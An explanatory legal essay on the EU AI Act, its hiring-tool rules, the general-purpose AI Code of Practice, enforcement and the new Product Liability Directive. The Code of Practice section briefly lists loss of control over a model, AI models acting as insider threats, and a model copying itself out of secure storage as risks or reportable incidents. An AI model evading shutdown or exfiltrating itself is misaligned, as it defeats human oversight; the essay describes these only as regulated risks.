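The *pacing problem* is that technology changes faster than law. Product law handles this by leaving the details to standards that engineers can revise, and rights law by letting judges apply broad principles to new facts. The *regulatory lens* concerns what a law treats as its object. If that object is a product, a discriminatory rejection looks like a malfunction in the tool, although the cause may be how one employer uses it. The 2023 version of Almada and Petit's paper had "a mismatch between means and ends" instead of this theme. *Institutional path dependence* means that organisations tend to keep working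 as they always have, so an authority that has spent decades checking electrical goods will not quickly become expert in equality law.

Oxford Law Blogs takes the more sceptical view that the rights language in EU digital law disguises administrative tools for coordinating 27 legal systems. That would explain why the Act contains so many paperwork requirements but little guidance on when an interference with a right is justified.

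The structural difference matters most in Article 6(3). The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page of its online edition of the Act, contains the test. A system for one of the uses in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm to the health, safety or fundamental rights" of people. To qualify, it must also meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
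- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling includes using personal data to predict how well someone will do a job, so the Rotterdam tool cannot use the exemption. Software that only sorts applications by language probably can. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasons and register the system.

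The Act defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition works well for health. If one heater gives one user in 100,000 a mild burn each year, and another gives one user in 1,000 a severe burn, the second is clearly riskier, and a regulator can set a threshold between them.

It is less clear what to measure when the harm is to a right. A provider could count the people whose interests the system interferes with, but many of those interferences may be lawful. It could instead count only violations, but it would then first have to know which interferences are justified, and that depends on who is using the system and why.

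Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show that the same age limit can be lawful for one job and unlawful for another. In *Wolf* (2010), the court accepted a German rule that set a maximum age of 30 for recruits to certain fire service jobs, because the work demanded exceptional physical fitness. In *Vital Pérez* (2014), it rejected the same limit for local police officers in the Spanish city of Oviedo, whose duties were generally less demanding. Software that enforced the limit would exclude everyone over 30 in both cases, so its provider could not tell from the software alone which use was lawful.

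This objection has limits, because rights law also deals in degrees. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, weighs how serious an interference is. The provider also avoids much of the work of judging severity, because the four conditions in Article 6(3) concern the system's function. But a system's function is an imperfect guide to its effect on rights. A provider might in good faith register a tool that checks whether applications are complete as exempt, because this looks like a narrow procedural task. If the tool discards every form with an empty "second surname" field, however, it could exclude most foreign applicants.

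### What a standard can measure

The same difficulty arises once a system is classified as high-risk, because the essential requirements use words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" and leave the detail to standards.

Suppose 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people over 40 apply for jobs, all equally qualified. The tool shortlists 300 of the younger group and 240 of the older. The selection rates are 30 per cent and 24 per cent, so the older group's rate is 0.8 times the younger group's. A technical standard can specify how to calculate this ratio and how many applicants to include, and it could also set a minimum ratio. American regulators adopted 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb minimum in 1978.

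EU discrimination law has no such fixed number. A court would ask what caused the gap and whether the employer can justify it. If the cause is the deduction for years since leaving school, and those years do not predict how well people do the job, even a ratio of 0.9 might be unlawful. A much lower ratio might be lawful for a job like the German firefighters'. The provider assesses the product once, but hundreds of employers may use it, and each must give its own justification, which can differ for each job.

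*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes methods for managing risks to fundamental rights as relatively immature compared with those for health and safety in product regulation. It raises doubts about how far product rules that must apply consistently across the EU can protect different rights, and recommends that regulators strongly emphasize learning quickly as they implement the Act. This suggests that part of the problem is inexperience, which may be overcome with time. More experience would improve the measurements, but it would not help a provider determine which gaps an employer can justify.

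If harmonised standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns", the Act lets the Commission write *common specifications* to use instead, provided that no suitable standard is available or expected soon. The Act also requires those who write standards to seek a balanced representation of interests, but a large software company can pay engineers to sit on a committee for years, which few anti-discrimination groups can afford.

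Still, there is a good case for measurement, because an applicant who suspects discrimination usually sees only her own rejection, while the provider can compare thousands. The provider needs special permission to use information about traits such as ethnicity or health, which data protection law tightly restricts. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the *AI Omnibus*, extended this permission to deployers and to the providers of other systems and models, without obliging them to look for bias.

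### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 comes closest to requiring a review of how a particular deployer's use affects people's rights. Before first using certain high-risk systems, some deployers must carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what specific harms might follow, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

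Few private employers will have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city that buys the Rotterdam tool must do the assessment. A bank must do one for software that scores loan applicants, but ordinarily not for software that scores its job applicants.

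The assessment also covers less than its name suggests. The deployer does not have to address whether it needs the system at all, or whether a less intrusive method would serve the same aim, as a human rights court would ask a government. An assessment that identifies a serious risk to a right and describes the complaint procedure can be complete without answering either question. EU data protection law is stricter, since its impact assessment must cover the necessity and proportionality of the processing. That requirement also applies to many private employers, so the bank would probably have to consider proportionality under data protection law, even though the AI Act does not require it.

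*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities can examine public-sector uses more rigorously. Providers' duties, by contrast, are fully harmonised so that AI systems can circulate freely. A national parliament therefore cannot simply add a stricter design rule if the requirements for hiring tools protect older applicants badly. It may regulate employers, because Article 2(11) permits national laws that give workers better protection when employers use AI. It is less certain whether that provision covers job applicants.

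### What a rejected applicant can do

A woman of 55 whom the Rotterdam tool has marked down can turn to two provisions of the Act. Under Article 85, as the law firm Steptoe explains, anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work. The Act does not entitle her to a decision on her own case or to compensation.

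The European Commission's *Article 86* is more useful to her, because it lets her demand an explanation from a deployer that based a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 does not give her a right to have the decision changed.

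AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and because data protection law already contains an equivalent right. But the two rights only partly overlap. The data protection rules on automated decisions mainly cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement, while Article 86 also covers decisions by a recruiter who reads an AI system's score and then decides. Many employers would say they hire this way, so Article 86 may help in exactly the cases where the data protection right is open to dispute.

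An explanation under the Act could give the applicant the evidence she needs for a claim under national discrimination law, which is older than the Act and does provide remedies. An equality body could also help her. Under the AI Omnibus, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or the deployer where necessary. Whether she can also sue the provider over a defective product is a question for product liability law.

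### Can a risk assessment respect rights?

Supporters of a "human rights risk-based approach" reply that rights and risk are compatible if the assessor grades risks to decide where to look first and how closely. The UN principles on business and human rights already rank harms by how grave they are, how many people they affect and how hard they are to put right. The assessor would then apply the tests of necessity and proportionality to each serious interference with a right, and would not treat it as acceptable merely because it was rare.

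The Act offers some support for this. When deciding whether to add a use to Annex III, the Commission must consider whether people can realistically opt out, how much power the deployer has over them and how easily the outcome can be reversed. These criteria would suit a hiring tool well, but Article 6(3) does not expressly require a provider to apply them when it decides whether its own system is exempt.

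A ban added by the AI Omnibus suggests another way to combine the two. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may place on the EU market an AI system intended to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The legislators explain in the recitals why they consider the resulting limits on free expression and on business justified and proportionate. They weighed these interests themselves, in advance, and gave providers a rule that engineers can work with.

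That was possible because an intimate image made without consent is almost never justified, whoever makes it. Age limits and most of the uses in Annex III are different. Someone has to judge their proportionality employer by employer, as the cases of the firefighters and the police officers show for age limits. The human rights risk-based approach is therefore a good answer to the claim that risk and rights can never mix, but it needs a duty that Article 27 imposes on only a few deployers.

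### The AI Omnibus postpones the rules

Most of the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Rotterdam company was due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date for systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also postponed the impact assessments under Article 27.

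The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late and so were the national authorities. The rules could in theory have applied anyway, because following a standard is voluntary and the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own product. But each company would have had to decide for itself what "acceptable" meant, without the protection of a presumption of conformity. The timetable for protecting applicants' rights under the Act therefore depended partly on the progress of private standards committees. The ban on age discrimination in employment, which needs no technical standard, applied throughout the delay.

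Because of the postponement, the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies before the rules that make a system high-risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus did not change. An employer could argue that it owes no explanation until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

If the Rotterdam company lawfully puts the first copy of its tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for those that only private employers use. The rule could discourage companies from fixing defects. To remove the age bias, the company might have to retrain the tool on different data, and if that counts as a significant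 change, the retrained version would have to meet all the new requirements.

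## What does the AI Act require of frontier developers?

The Rotterdam company's duties depend on what its tool is for. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT have no single purpose. The same model can rank job applicants, write software or explain a chemical reaction, and its developer often does not know which of these a customer has in mind. The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act did not specifically address such models. As Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains, legislators added them during the negotiations as a distinct category, with criteria independent of the Act's lists of sensitive uses. ("GPAI" is short for general-purpose AI.)

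The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with *systemic risk*, including the frontier developers.

### Which models carry systemic risk?

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the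 threshold rises whenever a leading developer releases a more capable model.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would take about twelve days.

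This number is a convenient test because developers can calculate it in advance, but it is crude. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It performed about as well as leading models but, going by its makers' statements, fell below the threshold. The European Commission could still designate it, for instance because of its number of users. The threshold may also catch too many models. The experts who drafted the EU's guidance for these providers assumed that the rules would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission is reviewing the figure.

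### Product rules without an intended purpose

Article 55 requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
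- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Much of this is recognisably product-safety regulation. The duties fall on the provider, compliance with a harmonised standard would create a presumption of conformity, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators can check once without certifying every vehicle that contains them. The comparison explains why lawmakers would regulate a model at all, but the EU also requires approval for each type of car, since a car with a sound engine can still be unsafe.

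The chapter on general-purpose models does not assess a model against an intended purpose. An inspector can check whether a toy is safe for a child to play with, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent test, so the rules depend on what the model can do and how widely it reaches. The model needs no CE mark or notified body, and the Commission supervises the provider directly. Article 55's duty to secure the servers protects people who may never have used the model, much as safety rules for a chemical plant protect its neighbours. In that respect, the article resembles regulation of a hazardous activity as much as regulation of goods.

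The Act's requirements for frontier developers are still far from the rights-violation framing, because the test is again whether a risk is acceptable. It also still matters whether a model has been placed on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before their release. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats some internal uses, including those that affect people's rights in the EU, as placing a model on the market.

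### The Code of Practice as a procedure

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or which risks a developer may accept. The Commission published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 to supply these details. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. The Code also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *GPAI Code of Practice*, by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the consultations, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety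 chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Suppose a signatory is training a model that may be unusually good at biology. The signatory first needs a *framework*, a document that explains when it will test its models, what level of risk it will accept and who is responsible. During training, it runs lighter tests at points chosen beforehand, such as after a certain amount of compute. Before release, it must complete a full assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, describes this assessment in detail.

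The assessment starts with identifying risks. The developer compiles its own list of risks that the model could pose and works out which are systemic. Whatever it concludes, it also has to assess four *specified* risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model could make attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or much worse;
- loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
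- cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation: the model could enable someone to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer then analyses each risk. For biological weapons, it would write scenarios of how someone might misuse the model and test whether the model helps them. One method is a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The developer combines the results with outside information, such as expert interviews and records of past incidents, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. It can express the estimate in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high".

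The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each specified risk, it must have defined *tiers*, which are measurable levels of capability. In biology, a low tier might be a model that explains published research, and a high tier one that can guide a novice through an entire laboratory procedure. At least one tier must be above the model's current capabilities. The developer must also allow a safety margin, because testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, and users may get around its safeguards. The developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

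If the risks are not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access only to vetted users at first. It must also protect the model from theft. At a minimum, the defences should be designed to withstand insiders and a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Under the Code, possible insiders include AI models themselves.

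Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. The report must justify the decision to proceed, describe the safeguards, include the relevant test results and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it may accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval before release.

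After release, the developer has to monitor the model and give independent evaluators free access to it, normally including the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the developer has to submit an initial report by a deadline that depends on the harm.

| What happened | Initial report due, after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
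| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

ALLAI mainly objects that developers set their own risk tiers and judge which risks are acceptable. It argues that no systemic risk should count as acceptable and that companies should not make that decision. Taken literally, a ban on all systemic risk would keep every frontier model off the market, since no safeguard reduces the chance of misuse to zero. The objection to companies deciding is stronger. Toy makers also judge their own products, but they can follow detailed standards for hazards that engineers have understood for decades, and no comparable standard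 exists for loss of control. Developers must justify their tiers to the AI Office, which can challenge them, but the company that wants to release the model always makes the first proposal.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

None of the four specified risks is discrimination, invasion of privacy or censorship. This omission caused the most serious political dispute over the Code.

The drafts had two lists of risks from the beginning, one compulsory and one for further consideration. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected that the first draft neglected documented harms to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024).

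The third draft, which CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates to 11 March 2025, went further in the direction CDT opposed. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, it changed the second list of risks from "additional" to "optional". Discrimination moved from the compulsory list to the optional one, which also included privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Developers would have to define risk tiers only for the four compulsory risks, and external assessors would examine only the risks the developer had selected.

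On 25 March the politicians who had led the negotiations on the AI Act protested in a public letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president in charge of technology. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, they argued that systemic risks can come simply from the large number of people who use a model, not only from its most advanced capabilities. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), 16 organisations and individuals, including the 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, supported the negotiators and complained that the process for discovering risks now let developers choose what to look for.

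One of the drafters' reasons for the change was to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. *Civil society's urgent warning* replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters had cited set out to address human rights meaningfully, so this approach carried the companies' own priorities over into the Code. That criticism is fair, because a company's existing practice shows what it has found convenient to test, which may differ from what the Act requires.

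The drafters' more substantial argument was that the companies using a model are better placed than its developer to prevent the harm. As the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains it, developers do not know everything that other companies will do with their models, so those companies should answer for applications that infringe human rights. The drafters added that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws deal with these risks better.

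The argument is persuasive for hiring, because whether an age limit is lawful depends on the job, and the developer of a general-purpose model knows nothing about the job. It is much weaker for harms that originate in the training data. If that data contains abuse images or private medical details, the developer may be the only one who can find and remove them, and no downstream use could make the abuse images acceptable.

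CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) also found gaps in the other laws. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Many AI systems fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, and providers of high-risk systems have to manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through the design of their own system or by giving adequate information.

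Suppose the Rotterdam company had licensed a general-purpose model and the bias against older applicants came from that model. CDT expects that the requirement would not cover the bias, because redesigning the hiring tool would probably not change the underlying model. This is slightly overstated, since the company could correct the scores or choose another model. But every company that built on the model would have to discover the bias by itself, while one test by the developer could find it for all of them.

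### Did the drafters add a condition to the Act?

CDT's central legal claim is that the drafters read the Act as requiring "a cause-and-effect relationship" between a model's high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk. On that reading, a developer could ignore discriminatory content that its model spreads to millions of people if an older, weaker model would have produced the same content.

The Act itself requires a link to capabilities. CDT attributes the words "specific to the high impact capabilities" to the draft Code, but Article 3(65) contains almost the same phrase. The structure of the definition also supports the drafters' reading. Reach and negative effects are alternative reasons why a risk has a significant impact on the market, and neither replaces the link to capabilities. In their statement on the final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the drafters call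 this link the core of the definition. The negotiators' view that widespread use is enough is hard to reconcile with the wording they agreed on.

However, a risk may be "specific to" frontier capabilities without being caused only by them. Recital 110, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, links systemic risks to a model's reach as well as its capabilities and gives discriminatory content as an example. Article 51 allows the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk because of its impact. If only frontier capabilities could create a systemic risk, the provider of a model designated for its huge number of users might have no systemic risks to assess, and the designation would achieve little. These arguments are good but not conclusive, because a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

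CDT has another argument that works even on the strict reading. It cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones but could be more prejudiced against it. If a form of discrimination gets worse as models improve, a developer cannot dismiss it as an old problem unrelated to advanced capabilities. The research concerns one type of prejudice, and others may well decline, but a developer can only find out by testing for them.

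The Act itself requires a link between the risk and advanced capabilities, so CDT was wrong to treat this condition as the drafters' invention. But CDT was right to object to how they applied it, because the Act does not justify assuming in advance that risks to fundamental rights lack such a link.

### What the final text requires

The published Code no longer has an optional list. Appendix 1.1 names five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. When developers compile their own list of risks, they must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, abuse images and democratic processes. Appendix 1.2 repeats the three elements of the Act's definition as essential characteristics, so the Code keeps the link to high-impact capabilities. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk, among them discriminatory bias and disregard for fundamental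 rights. Appendix 1.4 lists the four specified risks.

| | The four specified risks | Risks to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have to consider them? | Yes | Yes, when it compiles its list |
| When does it have to analyse them fully? | Always | When it concludes that a particular risk is systemic |
| How does it decide what is acceptable? | With measurable tiers based on capabilities | With such tiers, or with other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |

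The final version of the Code "tries to split the difference", as Gilbert + Tobin puts it. ALLAI welcomed the change and wrote that the Code no longer treats fundamental rights risks as secondary. That is less accurate, because a developer can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights and skip the rest of the procedure for those risks. But the developer must describe in its report how it looked for them, so the AI Office can see why it left one out.

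The European Commission may expect more of providers than the Code's text requires. Its press notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (August 2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks as examples of the large-scale harm that providers must address. The notice cannot change the Code, but it comes from the authority that enforces the Act.

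Legislators have since used the AI Omnibus to address two of the risks that the third draft had made optional. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. The ban applies to AI systems, and the European Union explains in the recitals that providers may still develop the underlying technical capabilities. This gives some support to the drafters' view that rules on particular systems can deal with harms to rights. But legislators needed a new law, which suggests that the existing ones were not enough.

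### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office had no formal powers to enforce them until 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Omnibus did not change the enforcement date. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the AI Office can use in sequence. Article 91 allows it to demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 allows it to require the provider to comply with its obligations or reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall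 the model. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission may make them legally binding and close the matter.

A provider can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, this limit applies whether the provider breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Christoph points out that the ceilings are higher under data protection law (4 per cent) and the Digital Services Act (6 per cent).

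Losing access to the EU market could cost a frontier developer more than a fine, but both are probably last resorts. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where these discussions are not enough. The Commission may be cautious partly because it lacks staff. Christoph describes the unit overseeing these developers' models as small and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

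People outside the companies have only a limited role. A provider's employees can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on a model have a separate channel for complaints about its provider. Anyone can use the general complaint tool, but it is for infringements by providers of the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A user who suspects that a chatbot discriminates against her can therefore complain about the chatbot but has no dedicated way to complain about the model behind it.

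## When can an injured person sue over a defective AI product?

The AI Act lets people harmed by a chatbot complain, but it doesn't let them claim compensation. To get compensation from the maker, they need product liability law, which the EU has just overhauled with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An official correction made that date one day earlier than in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the new national laws. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

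The start date is harder to apply to software than to physical goods because a company may update a chatbot every few weeks. Under the new directive, a *substantial modification* turns the chatbot into a new product with a new date. Unless product-safety law sets its own test, an update is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also adds a hazard or increases the risk. A bug fix in 2027 would leave an older chatbot under the 1985 rules, but switching it to a new model with new abilities would probably bring it under the new directive.

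### Software is a product, but information is not

The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers software on a device or in the cloud, paid or free, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software only if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

The recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021, when it held that bad health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction.

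Chatbots are harder to classify. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy have sued in California, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. In a European court, OpenAI could argue that the schedule was information, like the horseradish advice. The family could reply that the software generated it for one patient, in response to what she typed. The family's argument seems better because, according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution" and makers should design algorithms that prevent "hazardous product behaviour". But no court has yet applied the new wording to a chatbot.

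### What the public is entitled to expect

Courts judge whether a product is defective by the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, not by what one particular user expects. They consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, who is meant to use it and whether it can learn after release.

Foreseeable use includes foreseeable misuse, such as the ordinary behaviour of children. A clause forbidding teenagers to discuss self-harm would not by itself protect a chatbot company from liability. A warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. However, the release of a safer version does not prove that the old one was defective.

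It is easy to say what the public may expect of a car's brakes, but harder for a chatbot, which might handle millions of conversations well and a few disastrously. The directive sets no acceptable failure rate. Because the test concerns what people are *entitled* to expect, a developer's argument that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes would carry limited weight. An industry's reputation for unreliability need not lower the standard. A court would still have to choose what to compare the chatbot with, perhaps other chatbots or the safeguards that were technically possible.

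### Which losses count

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so clinical depression counts but ordinary distress does not. The directive excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Companies cannot claim. The claimant does not have to be a customer, so a pedestrian hit by a defective self-driving car has the same rights as its owner.

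Recital 24 lists "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" as types of damage that "should not by themselves trigger liability". The words "by themselves" leave limited room for claims involving these harms. If discrimination made a job applicant clinically depressed, she would have a personal injury and could claim for the cost of treatment. But she would have to show that the hiring tool was *unsafe*, a word that doesn't describe unfairness well, and that its bias had caused her illness.

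Legislators could add discrimination to the list of damage. The defect test would be harder to adapt, because a court would still assess the product's safety when the applicant's complaint is that it treated her unequally.

### Evidence and presumptions

Suppose a family suspects that a developer's own tests showed its chatbot's safeguards weakening in long conversations. The results are on the developer's servers. If the family produces enough evidence to make its claim plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile scattered records into a form the court can understand. The judge can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing.

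The duty to disclose evidence will be a large change in some countries. Reed Smith notes that Belgium's government accepts that the duty goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents. A developer that shows it needs evidence can also obtain it from the claimants. In a case over a teenager's death, that might mean the rest of the teenager's messages.

Article 10 also gives claimants some shortcuts in proving a defect and its causal link to the damage.

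| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

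The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for AI, and the recitals mention machine learning as a kind of complexity that could justify it. A claimant does not have to explain how the model works or how that makes proof difficult, but she does have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. This remains hard when a harm is visible only in statistics about many users.

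The presumption based on safety requirements will be weaker at first, because the EU has postponed much of the AI Act. One example in the recitals is a product that lacks legally required logs, but the Act's logging rule does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. It is also unclear whether a developer's duties under Article 55 count as product safety requirements, since those duties mostly concern how the company tests and reports.

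### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the *state-of-the-art* or *development risk* defence, a maker is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. Proving that the maker itself did not know of the defect is not enough.

Under the 1985 directive, the relevant knowledge was what was known when the maker put the product into circulation. Under the new directive, it also includes what becomes known while the product remains within the maker's control. For a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers, that control can last as long as the service exists. If researchers publish a serious flaw in March and the developer doesn't fix it, the developer can hardly defend itself in June by saying that nobody knew about the flaw at launch.

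The defence could still matter for behaviour that surprises everyone, depending on what has to be discoverable. It will rarely succeed if it is enough that experts knew language models could behave unpredictably, because they have known this for years. The defence is much more useful to manufacturers if the particular behaviour had to be discoverable. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports the first reading, which is stricter on manufacturers, but it does not mention the defence.

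Member states may also remove the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products.

If a frontier developer's model is a defective component of another company's product, an injured person can seek full compensation from either company. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the other company's design or instructions.

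### The law that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It covered claims based on *fault*, in which the injured person must show that someone was careless or broke a duty. National law would have decided which kinds of damage counted, so the proposal could have helped people with claims for discrimination or invasion of privacy.

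The proposal would not have created a new right to compensation, but it would have made existing claims easier to prove. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. Under certain conditions, the court could also have presumed that a breach had led to the system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

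The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. The withdrawal most affected people whose claims concern rights. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. The court held that EU discrimination law did not entitle her to know whether the company had hired someone else, although its refusal to tell her could count as evidence. The directive would have given an applicant in her position a way to seek the records of a high-risk hiring tool.

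### National laws are running late

Member states have to write the Product Liability Directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. In June about a third had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Twelve more had drafts, including Germany and the Netherlands. Seven, among them France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps, and Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

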